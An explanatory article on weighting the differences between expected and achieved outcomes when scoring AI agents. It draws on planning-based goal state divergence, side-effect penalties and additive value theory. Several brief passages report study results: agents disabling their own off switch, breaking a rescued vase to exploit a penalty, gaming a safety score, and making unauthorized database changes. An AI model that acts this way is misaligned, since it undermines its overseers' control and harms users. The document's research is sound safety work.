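# Weighting outcome differences when scoring an AI agent against human expectations

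## The scoring problem and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent (a program or robot that chooses and carries out its own actions) can complete the task a person gave it and still leave the world in a state the person did not expect. Scoring the agent against human expectations means assigning a number to the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. This difference usually has several parts, some trivial and some serious, so the score needs a rule for how much each part counts. The terms for describing the difference come mainly from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. The methods for weighting its parts come from decision analysis, which studies how people can choose sensibly when they care about several things at once.

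Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, illustrate the gap with a robot in a greenhouse. A user asks the robot to water some plants under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose instead, because its optimal plan involves one, and sprays everything, including the lamps. This fulfills the literal request, but the sudden temperature change shatters the lamps, sparks fall on the plants, and the greenhouse catches fire. The user did not know the robot could use a hose and so never thought to rule it out.

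Weld and Etzioni (1994) raised this worry earlier, in *The First Law of Robotics*. They imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They commented that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good". The scoring problem follows from this remark, because scoring an agent requires deciding how much better some ways are than others.

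### What an instruction leaves open

A state describes the world at one moment by giving the values of a list of features, which are variables such as the number of broken lamps or whether the floor is dry. Planning researchers call a true-or-false feature a fluent. A goal specification gives the values of only some features. In the formalism that Sikes and her co-authors use, a sequence of actions solves the task if the specified features have those values at the end, whatever has happened to the others.

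Many different states can satisfy the same goal. A world with 20 fluents has 2^20 possible states, or just over a million. A goal that fixes two of the fluents still allows 2^18 of them, or 262,144, though a given robot could reach only some. Sikes (2025) also observes, in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, a master's thesis that develops the greenhouse work, that many fluents may describe a state while far fewer describe a goal.

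The user has in mind one state, or a small family of states, out of all those that would satisfy the request. The expected state is the one the user thought the agent would leave behind, including everything the instruction did not mention. The achieved state is the one the agent left behind. *Goal Alignment* (2023) treats the stated goal as part of a larger true goal that the user never fully specifies, and considers a robot that tries to recreate the final state the human expected. Sikes and colleagues note that comparing only final states can still account for what happens along the way, because one can always add a fluent that records an intermediate event, for instance that the robot at some point sprayed a lamp, and read its value at the end.

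People leave much unsaid partly because they could not say it all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room holds many other things that a robot might damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world therefore gives no weight to the rest.

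People also rely on shared context. A user who says "delete old documents to free up space" assumes that current projects and files without a backup will be kept. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements like these, and the best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. They had excluded any scenario that all their trial models passed, so the figure describes hard cases, and stronger models have come out since. The user's mistaken belief about what the robot could do is a further cause in the greenhouse example, and no amount of common sense on the robot's part would remove it.

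An agent that is unsure about a constraint could ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working from incomplete instructions, found that agents seldom do this and that they comply less when constraints are unclear.

### Two runs of the same task

A milder version of the greenhouse task tests a scoring rule better than a fire does, since almost any rule would score a fire badly. Suppose the robot waters the plants every time, and the outcome can differ from the user's expectation in four respects. The table gives the limits of each and the results of two runs.

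| | Expected (best) | Worst | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps broken | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Water on the floor | 0 litres | 20 litres | 0 litres | 5 litres |
| Delay | 0 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Pail out of place | no | yes | no | yes |

The simplest score counts the ways in which the outcome differs from what the user expected. Run A gets 1 and run B gets 3, so run B looks three times as bad. Many people would still call run A worse, because somebody has to buy and fit two new lamps and there may be glass among the plants. Run B is a quarter of an hour late, and somebody has to mop the floor and put the pail back.

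That judgment is a presumption, because the runs are invented, but it has indirect support. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports two surveys, with 180 valid responses each, about side effects that endanger nobody. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a household robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. In the survey on self-driving cars, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. A count would treat these two the same, since each is a single departure from a good ride. Respondents said what they would tolerate but did not trade one side effect against another, so the surveys support the claim that severity matters but do not show how much of one harm equals a given amount of another.

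Goal state divergence is the set of fluents on which the expected and achieved final states differ, and the size of that set gives a count of the differences. The count works well at the extremes. Sikes contrasts a watering pail left in an unexpected spot with "a greenhouse of flames", and a fire changes many fluents at once. Between those extremes, the number of changes is not a reliable guide to how serious they are. Sikes acknowledges that the work treated all fluents the same and left it to later research to separate benign differences from hazardous ones.

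The count also depends on how the list is written. If each lamp has its own fluent, run A's score rises from 1 to 2, even though the same two lamps are broken. Amodei and colleagues described the general problem in 2016 for penalties on the distance between two states. They noted that a spinning fan can be either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the state is described and how distance is measured. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, repeats the warning.

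The difficulty also arises outside invented greenhouses. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured the damage that agents do to business databases by comparing the whole database before and after each run. Each tool has a severity grade, and a run takes the grade of its worst unauthorized change. In one run a model reassigned 189 customer-service cases without authorization, and the run still scored LOW, because reassigning a case is a LOW action and repeating it does not raise the grade. This rule has the opposite fault from a count, since it reflects how bad the worst change was but not how many changes there were. Khurdi kept the scale as it was, on the ground that a term for volume would need "a defensible exchange rate between breadth and kind", which he did not have. Weights supply an exchange rate of that sort.

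### Value functions, attributes, ranges and weights

A value function assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for states a person prefers. The gap between the expected and achieved states can then be measured as a difference in value. The achieved state can have a higher value than the expected one, and Amodei and colleagues remark that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In the greenhouse example, the expected level of each feature is also the best one, so any departure from it lowers the value.

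An attribute is a feature, or a group of features, with a measurable scale and stated best and worst levels. For example, "lamps broken" is an attribute that combines four fluents, one per lamp, into a scale from 0 to 4.

The range of an attribute is the difference between its best and worst levels in the cases being compared. In the example, the range for delay is 60 minutes. In a batch of runs where the slowest robot finished five minutes late, the range would be five minutes.

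An attribute's weight is the share of total value that comes from moving it across its whole range, so the weight has no meaning without the range. Someone who thinks that "lamps matter more than delay" has not yet given a weight, because the claim might be true when comparing four lamps with a five-minute delay but false when comparing one lamp with a day's delay. Official British guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, likewise explains that preferences among options depend on both the relative importance of the criteria and how far apart the best and worst options are on each.

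A little algebra shows what the weights have to do. Write L, W, D and P for the weights of lamps, water, delay and pail. Assume for the moment that value falls evenly along each range and that losses on different attributes simply add up, neither of which is true in general. Run A goes halfway along the range for lamps and loses L/2. Run B goes a quarter of the way along the ranges for water and delay and the whole way along the range for the pail, so it loses W/4 + D/4 + P. Run A is therefore the worse run exactly when

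L > W/2 + D/2 + 2P.

With four equal weights of 0.25, run A loses 0.125 and run B loses 0.375. The bare count gave the same three-to-one ratio, so measuring each attribute on its own range is not enough to produce the common-sense verdict that run A is worse. The main reason is that the pail's attribute is yes-or-no, with nothing between its best and worst levels. A pail in the wrong place therefore counts as a total loss on that attribute, while two smashed lamps count as half of a total loss on theirs. Anyone who thinks run A is worse must give the pail a much smaller weight than the lamps. How much smaller depends on what the user says and how the user is asked.

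Weld and Etzioni preferred to rank outcomes by a strict order of priority instead of by weights. Their agent must never violate a "dont-disturb" constraint, even if that means refusing the task, but it honors a "restore" constraint, a duty to tidy up afterwards, only where the task allows. They set aside utility functions, the numerical alternative, largely because these turn planning into a search for the best plan when any acceptable one would do. In the greenhouse, an intact lamp might fall under "dont-disturb" and the pail's place under "restore". That agrees with intuition about runs A and B and requires no numbers. But a strict order also makes one cracked lamp worse than a flooded floor, a lost hour and a missing pail together, and it cannot rank two outcomes that break rules of the same priority.

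### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

The user is the obvious source of the weights, since the expectation is the user's. But few users will answer a questionnaire before having an agent water their plants, so a benchmark's designer or a panel of other people may have to choose the weights instead.

A score is less useful if its weights are unstable. Suppose the user's answers on Monday make L large enough for run A to be the worse run, but their answers to a differently worded question on Thursday do not. The two runs swap ranks although nothing in the greenhouse has changed. Some revision is normal and healthy. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* notes that analysts may return to the weighting stage after sensitivity analysis, in which they alter the inputs to see whether the result changes. Reconsidering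 a weight for a stated reason is better than letting it drift unnoticed.

Another option is to assign no weights. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) grades the final state of every simulated business and mailbox in its tests, but it reports what it calls protected outcomes as counts with bounds and does not combine them into a score that usefulness could offset. This avoids false precision, but anyone choosing between a more helpful agent and a more careful one must still weigh helpfulness against care, and will now do so privately.

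The evidence on these questions comes from theory and controlled experiments. Theorems establish the conditions a person's preferences must meet before a weighted sum represents them. Finding out whether a particular user's preferences meet those conditions, and what the weights are, requires asking people. In experiments, researchers change an attribute's range or split it into parts, then check whether the weights people give respond as they should. These experiments can expose a faulty method, but they are less useful for determining which of two conflicting answers is the person's real view, if there is one. Applying their results to judgments about AI agents requires a further inference.

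Surveys that ask people the same questions on separate occasions are the natural way to test whether weights last and whether different people share them. When an answer changes, the respondent may have changed their mind or may have been partly guessing both times, and distinguishing the two takes careful survey design.

Agent benchmarks record how often agents leave unexpected changes behind and what kinds of changes they are, but contain much less about how bad the changes are. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, checks whether each change an agent made was authorized but does not grade the severity of its consequences. Tests of weighting rules on AI outputs are more relevant because they compare the scores from rival rules with a reference judgment of the same outputs. The reference limits how well a rule can do in such a test, and a reference based on human opinion may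 be as unstable as the weights themselves.

Simulation and sensitivity analysis can be used without agreement on the weights. If one agent beats another under every set of weights that anybody would defend, the choice between them does not depend on the exact numbers. But which of runs A and B is worse depends on the weights, and simulation cannot determine which of those weights a reasonable person would hold.

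## Formal measures of the gap between achieved and expected states

Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence (GSD) within classical planning, which represents a state as the set of fluents that are true and treats all others as false. An action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects that add some fluents to the state and delete others. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

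The definition needs two such models. One describes what the robot can do, and the other describes what the user believes about the robot. They have the same fluents and the same goal, but in the greenhouse the action of using the hose would be missing from the user's model. Write s_H for the final state of the plan the user expects, worked out in the user's model, and s_R for the final state of the robot's plan in the robot's model. Then

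GSD = s_H Δ s_R,

where Δ is the symmetric difference, the set of fluents that are true in exactly one of the two states. Both plans satisfy the goal, so the fluents in the goal always agree, and only matters that the instruction left open can enter the set.

Scoring the two greenhouse runs this way requires turning quantities into true-or-false facts. Suppose there are seven fluents: one for each of the four lamps being broken, and one each for a wet floor, a late finish and a pail out of place. If the user expected all seven to be false, run A differs on two fluents, one for each broken lamp, and run B differs on three. Five litres of water count the same as twenty, since either amount makes the floor wet.

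### Bounds for an unknown expectation

Calculating GSD exactly requires the user's model and the user's plan. Sikes and colleagues assume the model is available, either because researchers can learn it or because the user has worked with an earlier version of the robot. The plan is harder to know because the user could have any of several in mind.

They therefore bound the size of the set. The upper bound, GD↑, is the largest number of differing fluents across all pairs of plans, with one plan from each model. The lower bound, GD↓, is the smallest. The true number lies between them, and if the upper bound is zero, the two final states must match.

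The bounds can be far apart, because "all plans" includes plans that nobody would expect. In one such plan in Sikes's thesis, the robot turns ten full circles before it waters anything. As long as the robot can reach a hose, some plan uses it, so moving the hose further away doesn't change the upper bound. In an appendix, Sikes reduces the set of plans by assuming that people are less likely to choose plans with higher costs, and dropping plans below some probability. In the simplest version, only optimal plans remain. The resulting interval is more informative, but it can miss the true value if the user expected something inefficient.

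The thesis also approximates GSD by the gap between the bounds, GD↑ − GD↓, and compares this gap to a confidence interval. The gap can only measure uncertainty about the divergence. If both bounds equal 5, the gap is zero even though the states differ on five fluents.

Scoring a finished run is easier than predicting one, because the scorer can observe s_R and only has to consider the user's possible plans. Suppose the scorer doesn't know whether the user expected the robot to return the pail to its shelf or leave it beside the plants. If the user expected it on the shelf, run A scores 2 and run B scores 3, as before. If the user expected it beside the plants, run A scores 3, because the robot unexpectedly put the pail away, and run B scores 2. Both runs have a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 3, so the count cannot rank them until the scorer finds out where the user expected the pail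 to be.

### Computing the bounds with a planner

Sikes and colleagues turn each bound into a single problem for a cost-optimal planner, a program that searches for plans and guarantees that the one it returns has the lowest cost. Every fluent and every action appears twice, once for the robot's world and once for the world as the user imagines it. The combined plan has three stages.

1. The planner chooses actions from the user's model until the goal holds in the imagined world. A switching action then disables the user's set of actions and enables the robot's.
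2. The planner chooses robot actions until the goal holds in the robot's world. A second switching action disables these as well, which freezes both final states.
3. The planner compares the two worlds one fluent at a time. Each fluent has four check actions, for true in the robot's world only, true in the user's only, true in both and false in both. Only the check that fits the two final states is available. It marks the fluent as compared, and the combined plan is complete only when every fluent has its mark.

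The costs assigned to the checks determine whether the combined plan gives the upper or lower bound. Ordinary actions cost 1 and switching is free. For the upper bound, a check that finds disagreement is free, while one that finds agreement costs more than 2^(2n), where n is the number of fluents in one world. The lowest-cost combined plan therefore has the fewest agreements, and GD↑ is the number of disagreement checks in it. For the lower bound, the two check costs are swapped, and GD↓ is the number of disagreement checks in the lowest-cost plan.

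The large cost ensures that the comparison always outweighs the length of the plans. A world with n fluents has 2^n states, so a plan that never visits a state twice has at most 2^n − 1 actions. Two such plans together have at most 2^(n+1) − 2 actions, which is less than 2^(2n). The planner will therefore take a detour of any length if it changes the result of a single check.

An implementation should take the costs from the paper's Propositions 3 and 4, as the description above does. The propositions use P1 for the cost of agreement and P2 for the cost of disagreement, but the paper's list of check actions reverses the two. The thesis has the same mismatch. A programmer who combined the list with the propositions' settings would compute the lower bound instead of the upper one.

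### What the experiments measured

The evaluation was about environment design, which means changing the robot's surroundings in advance so that its behavior matches expectations. Sikes and colleagues took five problems from each of five domains in the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running lifts and delivering packages. They made five variants of each problem, 125 in all. The robot's model was the original problem. For the user's model, they deleted five random facts from the initial state, which made those facts false in that model. The program had to find the smallest set of changes to the initial states that brought both bounds to zero.

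The outcome measure was run time. In four domains, the method was roughly four to five times as fast as trying out possible designs one by one. On the first block-stacking problem, it took an average of 74 seconds, compared with 387. In the package-delivery domain, it was only about one and a half times as fast.

These figures are a poor guide to how much computation a nonzero divergence takes. The researchers rewrote the goals so that all plans for a problem ended in the same state. They could then test whether the upper bound was zero by checking if any plan produced at least one disagreement, so they didn't need the slower cost-optimal planners. The problems were also small, with 38 to 95 fluents. A further test in the thesis, on lift problems, allowed nonzero divergence, and both bounds fell as the number of permitted changes rose from one to five.

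The experiments are good evidence that a planner can find changes that remove a divergence. But no person judged any of the outcomes, so the experiments give no reason to think that people would regard a GSD of 6 as worse than a GSD of 3.

### Weights as check costs

Sikes's thesis gave every fluent the same importance. She and her co-authors published a version at the AAAI conference in March 2026, and its abstract does not mention weights either.

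The planner construction can take weights with little change, although neither the preprint nor the thesis does this. Each fluent i has a whole-number weight w_i, and the weighted divergence D is the sum of the weights of the fluents in s_H Δ s_R. K is any number above 2^(2n).

For the lower bound, agreement on a fluent has cost 0 and disagreement on fluent i has cost K·w_i. The combined plan's total cost is then K·D plus the number of ordinary actions. Because the weights are whole numbers, different values of D differ by at least 1, so their check costs differ by at least K. Using fewer ordinary actions cannot offset that difference, so the minimum-cost plan has the smallest possible D. Dividing its total check cost by K gives the bound.

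The upper bound is found by assigning a cost of zero to disagreement on fluent i and K·w_i to agreement. If W is the sum of all the weights, the checks add K·(W − D) to the plan's cost, so a minimum-cost plan has the largest possible D. Setting every weight to 1 gives the original count. Requiring whole-number weights is a mild restriction because only the ratios between weights matter, so two-decimal weights can be multiplied by 100.

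Suppose a broken lamp has weight 10, a wet floor 2, and a late finish and a misplaced pail 1 each. The table shows what happens to the runs when the expectation about the pail is uncertain.

| | User expected pail on shelf | User expected pail by plants |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, count | 2 | 3 |
| Run B, count | 3 | 2 |
| Run A, weighted | 20 | 21 |
| Run B, weighted | 4 | 3 |

With these made-up weights, run A is clearly worse in both columns, so there is no need to ask about the pail. Weights can make a score depend less on exact knowledge of the expected state if the doubtful parts of that state carry little weight.

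Graded quantities need several fluents. A spill could have one fluent for at least 5 litres and others for at least 10, 15 and 20, so a 12-litre spill makes two of them true. The four weights add up to the weight of the whole attribute over its range from a dry floor to 20 litres. Adding weights is valid only if the user's preferences meet certain conditions, which decision theorists have worked out exactly.

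### How the encoding changes the count

Sikes's thesis reproduces the stacking action from Blocksworld, a standard domain in which a robot arm rearranges blocks. The arm can put one block on another only if the top of the lower block is clear, so the domain has a fluent for whether each block is clear. These fluents are convenient for planning but distort the count.

Suppose the user expected block A to be on block B, and the robot left it on the table. Three fluents differ: "A is on B", "A is on the table" and "B is clear". If the robot had left A on a third block, C, four would differ, because C would no longer be clear. One misplaced block therefore scores 3 or 4, depending on where it ended up. Other encodings that describe the blocks equally well give different scores. Without the "clear" fluents, whose values follow from the positions of the blocks, the score would be 2 in both cases,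 and with a single variable for the position of each block, it would be 1.

Weights can correct this. If the "clear" fluents have a weight of 0 and each fluent that states a block's position has a weight of 1, the weighted divergence is exactly twice the number of misplaced blocks, as long as the arm ends up empty. But the weights then both correct for the encoding and express how much a change matters, and only the second is a question for the user. No user could sensibly say how bad it is that B is clear, beyond the fact that A is not on B. It makes more sense to ask users how much a misplaced block matters and let the modeller divide that weight among the fluents.

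Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the state is divided into fluents. With one fluent per lamp, the greenhouse lamps can contribute up to 4 points as a group, but with a single fluent for "some lamp is broken" they can contribute at most 1. People who assign weights by hand make a related error called splitting bias.

### Side-effect penalties

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, have developed similar measures to discourage side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) break these penalties into two parts, a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation, where β sets how much side effects count overall. The baseline is usually the starting state or the state that would have come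 about if the agent had done nothing, neither of which depends on what anyone expected.

Both baselines can produce strange behavior. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, including one where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt, since eating it would be an irreversible change. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. With inaction as the baseline, several versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Using the user's expected state as the baseline would remove both incentives, since the user expects the customer to eat and the vase to survive, but it requires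 finding out what the user expects.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible change then receives the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has cut off:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here s′ is the baseline, s_t is the current state, and the sum covers all |S| possible states s. In the simplest version, for a world without chance events, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a world where the shortest path required pushing a box into a corner, where the agent could never recover it. The penalty for failing to preserve a way back did not prevent this under any baseline, whereas relative reachability led to nearly optimal behavior under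 all of them. However, they chose β for each penalty using a hidden performance score that encoded the designer's true preferences, which would not be available outside a test environment.

Relative reachability is not very sensitive to the amount of damage. Take a world of n vases, each intact or broken, where broken vases can't be mended. At the start the agent can reach all 2^n combinations. After it breaks k vases it can reach only 2^(n−k), so the penalty is 1 − 2^(−k). The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and just under 1 for a hundred, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized less than twice as much as breaking one. The penalty also doesn't depend on an object's value, so it is 0.5 whether the first object broken is an antique or a jam jar.

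The formula penalizes irreversibility, which often accompanies severity but is a different property. In the greenhouse, the formula happens to agree with common sense. Leaving the delay aside, run A has a penalty of 0.75 for its two lamps if the robot cannot replace them, and run B has a penalty of 0 if the robot could mop the floor and return the pail. But if the robot could fit spare lamps from a cupboard, run A's penalty would also be 0, even though the user came back to broken glass.

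Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability is a special case of a more general form, the value-difference measure:

d = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s_t)).

Each x is a source of value, V_x(s) is how much of it is available from state s, w_x is its weight, and f converts the difference into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources of value are the states an agent might want to reach, each with weight 1/|S|. For a related measure called attainable utility, they are a set of reward functions, also weighted equally, and V_x is the most reward the agent could still collect. The general form therefore allows w_x to reflect importance, but both measures keep it constant. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value access to some states much more than others, and they suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback, though they did not test this. The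 criticism that impact penalties cannot distinguish grave effects from trivial ones applies to the equal-weight versions, but better weights could address it.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test environment and measured deviation as a distance. The environment is a grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which are simple but produce complicated patterns. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns, and a careless agent will destroy others in the process. To score a run, the benchmark compares the board with what it would have been without the agent, averaging each over 1,000 time steps because some patterns never settle down. The deviation is the earth-mover distance, which is the least total effort needed to rearrange one distribution of cells into the other.

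Moving a single cell one square adds tanh(1/5), or about 0.2, to the measured gap. Moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and creating or deleting a cell adds 1. A symmetric difference would give 2 for a move of any length, since one square empties and another fills. A measure that accounts for distance could likewise count a pail left one step from its shelf as a smaller error than a pail left in the next room.

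Distance does not measure importance either, so SafeLife's designers relied on their own judgment. SafeLife computes a deviation for each type of cell, but its safety score for an agent counts only green cells, in effect giving them a weight of 1 and all other cells a weight of 0. Green cells belong to fragile patterns, whereas yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance.

Wainwright and Eckersley insist that nobody should use these weights in training. A penalty aimed at green cells would teach an agent to pass this test, which is meant to measure whether the agent avoids side effects that nobody has listed. Their training penalty was the same for every changed cell. It made agents somewhat safer on boards that were otherwise still, but large penalties led them to do nothing. The warning also applies to a weighted score of expectation gaps, which may stop measuring an agent's general care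 once developers train agents on that score.

### Surprises and losses

An agent can also leave things better than its user expected. Suppose a lamp was broken that morning, the user expects it to still be broken, and the robot mends it. With the weights used above, the weighted divergence is 10, the same as if the robot had broken a lamp. The loss of value, which is the value of the expected state minus that of the achieved state, is −10, a credit to the robot. Counting only the losses on each attribute gives 0.

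If the robot mends one lamp and breaks another, the divergence is 20, the loss of value is 0, and the score that ignores gains is 10.

Loss of value ranks runs of the same task only by how good their final states are. The value of the expected state appears in both runs' scores and cancels out when they are compared, so the expectation only sets the zero point. Suppose the user would rather have the pail on its shelf than beside the plants. Run A is then 16 points worse than run B whichever place the user expected, whereas the weighted divergences in the table differ by 16 points in one column and 18 in the other. A score whose rankings are meant to reflect expectations must therefore penalize surprises, or at least not let gains offset losses.

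Divergence is the better choice where people rely on things being as they expect. A colleague may look for the pail in its usual spot, or a program may need a file that an agent has moved to a tidier folder. Divergence is also safer when nobody knows whether the user would welcome a change. For example, Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its own off switch. With inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalized only losses, but not under versions that penalized any change. They add that penalizing every change can also hinder improvements the designer wants.

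Ignoring gains is often the sensible compromise for routine tasks. Few people would want to mark a robot down for finishing ten minutes early, or to let the early finish make up for a broken lamp. The planner construction allows this because it has two separate disagreement checks for each fluent. For the lower bound, a lamp that is unexpectedly broken can add a penalty of K·10, while one that is unexpectedly intact adds nothing. Loss of value, which lets gains offset losses, suits a buyer who is choosing between agents and cares only about the overall result.

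The original greenhouse table leaves no room for a pleasant surprise, so all three scores agree there.

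## Conditions under which a weighted sum is valid

A weighted score adds the loss on one attribute to the loss on the next. Decision analysts write the general form as an additive value function,

v(x) = Σ_i w_i v_i(x_i).

Here x_i is the level of attribute i in state x. The function v_i turns that level into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights w_i add up to 1. Each v_i can be a curve, so it can represent a user who minds the first litre on the floor more than the twentieth.

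A weighted sum requires the trade-off between two outcome differences to stay the same whatever the other differences are. If 20 litres of water is as bad as an hour's delay, it must be as bad whatever has happened to the lamps, because the lamps add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancel out. A user may not agree with this.

### The representation theorem

This restriction is called preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if trade-offs within the group do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. When this holds for every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

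Attributes are mutually preferentially independent whenever an additive value function represents a person's preferences. The converse also holds for three or more attributes. If they are mutually preferentially independent and a few technical conditions are met, some additive value function ranks all states exactly as the person does. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of this in 1960 using topology. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed an algebraic approach in 1964, and Krantz and colleagues extended it in a 1971 treatise on measurement. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook introduced the theory to practising decision analysts.

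The technical conditions for the algebraic version, as set out by Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, are roughly these:

- The person can compare any two states, and the comparisons are transitive.
- At least three of the attributes make a difference to the person.
- If one level of an attribute makes a state better than some target and another level makes it worse, a level in between makes it exactly as good (restricted solvability).
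- Equal steps of value along an attribute, however small, eventually pass any level of it (the Archimedean condition).

The resulting function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Once the analyst has fixed the ranges, only one set of weights is correct.

### Why two attributes need a further condition

Suppose a user cares only about water and delay, and considers 5 litres as bad as 15 minutes and 10 litres as bad as 30 minutes. Under any additive function, 10 litres with a 15-minute delay must be as bad as 5 litres with a 30-minute delay. The user could think the second combination is worse and still always prefer less water and less delay, which is all that preferential independence requires when there are two attributes. The Thomsen condition is the additional requirement that rules out such preferences.

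A third attribute makes it unnecessary. Suppose the robot's mistakes also cost the user money, and a bill of £8 is as bad as 10 litres of water, and therefore as bad as 30 minutes. Three steps then follow from mutual preferential independence.

1. 10 litres and 15 minutes is as bad as £8 and 15 minutes, because the delay does not affect the trade-off between water and money.
2. 5 litres and 30 minutes is as bad as 5 litres and £8, because the water does not affect the trade-off between delay and money.
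3. 5 litres and £8 is as bad as 15 minutes and £8, because the bill does not affect the trade-off between water and delay.

All four outcomes are therefore equally bad, so the Thomsen condition holds without being assumed. The argument relies on solvability because it requires a sum of money that exactly matches 10 litres.

### True-or-false features

Fluents do not satisfy solvability, because the pail has no intermediate position that would balance a given amount of water. In work on relaxing this condition, Gonzales points out that the standard theorems require solvability on every attribute, so they exclude problems with discrete attributes.

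With finitely many states, independence is no longer enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with two attributes, one with levels a, b and c and the other with levels d, e and f. Their ranking of the nine combinations satisfies independence, but two of its comparisons together imply that v(a) + v(f) is greater than v(c) + v(d), and two others imply the opposite, so no numbers can satisfy both. The exact conditions for the finite case form an infinite series, and no finite part is sufficient for all problems.

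Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can still check whether any weights fit a particular set of judgments. Each judgment gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. For instance, judging run A worse than run B gives L > W/2 + D/2 + 2P. If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, the user can reconsider a judgment, or the scorer can choose weights that contradict as few judgments as possible. When the judgments are few, finding weights that fit is weak evidence that the user's preferences are additive, because four adjustable weights will fit most short lists of comparisons, even when the preferences are not additive.

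### Ranking runs, measuring differences and averaging

Preferential independence concerns only which of two states is better. People often confuse it with two stronger conditions that also lead to weighted sums.

| Condition | What must not depend on the other attributes | Use of the score that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Trade-offs within a group of attributes | Ranking runs |
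| Difference independence | The size of an improvement on one attribute | Reporting how much worse one run is |
| Additive independence | Preferences between gambles, beyond the odds on each attribute separately | Comparing agents by their average score |

With the illustrative weights used for planner costs, run A scored 20 and run B scored 4. Squaring the scores gives 400 and 16, which keeps the ranking but makes A 25 times as bad as B instead of five times. If the scores are only meant to rank runs, there is no reason to prefer either ratio. To say that A is five times as bad, the scorer needs a value function that also represents strength of preference.

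Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, worked out when such a function exists. For the additive form, it is enough that the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, that at least one of them is difference independent of the others, and that preferences and strengths of preference agree with each other in an obvious way. (A 1997 note, *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, added a technical condition that their theorem on additive and multiplicative forms had missed.)

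Difference independence can fail even when preferential independence holds. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is length in years and u(c) depends on yearly consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these do not depend on the third, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive function ranks lives correctly. But the same improvement in health adds more value to a longer life, so difference independence fails.

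That causes errors when an analyst draws the value curves one attribute at a time. This person would naturally say that 0.6 is the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, but the correct additive function puts the midpoint at about 0.45. Adding up the natural answers can give the wrong ranking. With equal weights on quality and length, and consumption held fixed, two years in perfect health score 0.60 and 18 years at a quality of 0.6 score 0.55, yet the person's own function ranks the 18 years much higher.

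Preferential independence is enough for a ranking in principle, but the usual shortcut for building the score also relies on difference independence. Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody uses the correct procedure because it involves very difficult trade-offs. Designers of agent scores who draw a separate severity curve for each kind of damage take the same shortcut.

Some theorists doubt that strength of preference means anything, because no choice a person makes reveals it directly. Smith and Dyer consider a more concrete reading, in which run A is five times as bad as run B if the user would pay five times as much to undo it. They find that this reading requires the same independence conditions, and also that how much the user would pay for other attributes doesn't depend on how much money the user has.

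Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, define additive independence as indifference between pairs of gambles like the following. One robot breaks every lamp and finishes an hour late on half of its runs, and makes no mistakes on the rest. A second robot breaks every lamp on half of its runs and finishes an hour late on the other half. A weighted sum gives both robots an average loss of (L + D)/2, where L is the loss from breaking every lamp and D is the loss from finishing an hour late. A user who particularly wants to avoid both failures in the same run would choose the second robot, but ranking the two by average score would not reflect that preference.

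Anyone who hires a robot for one afternoon based on its average score is taking a gamble. The scorer also can't assume that weights taken from judgments about finished runs will apply to such gambles. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (1984) compares functions built from strength-of-preference judgments with functions built from choices between gambles, and reports that people answer the two kinds of question differently.

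### Testing independence in an interview

The test of preferential independence is simple to describe.

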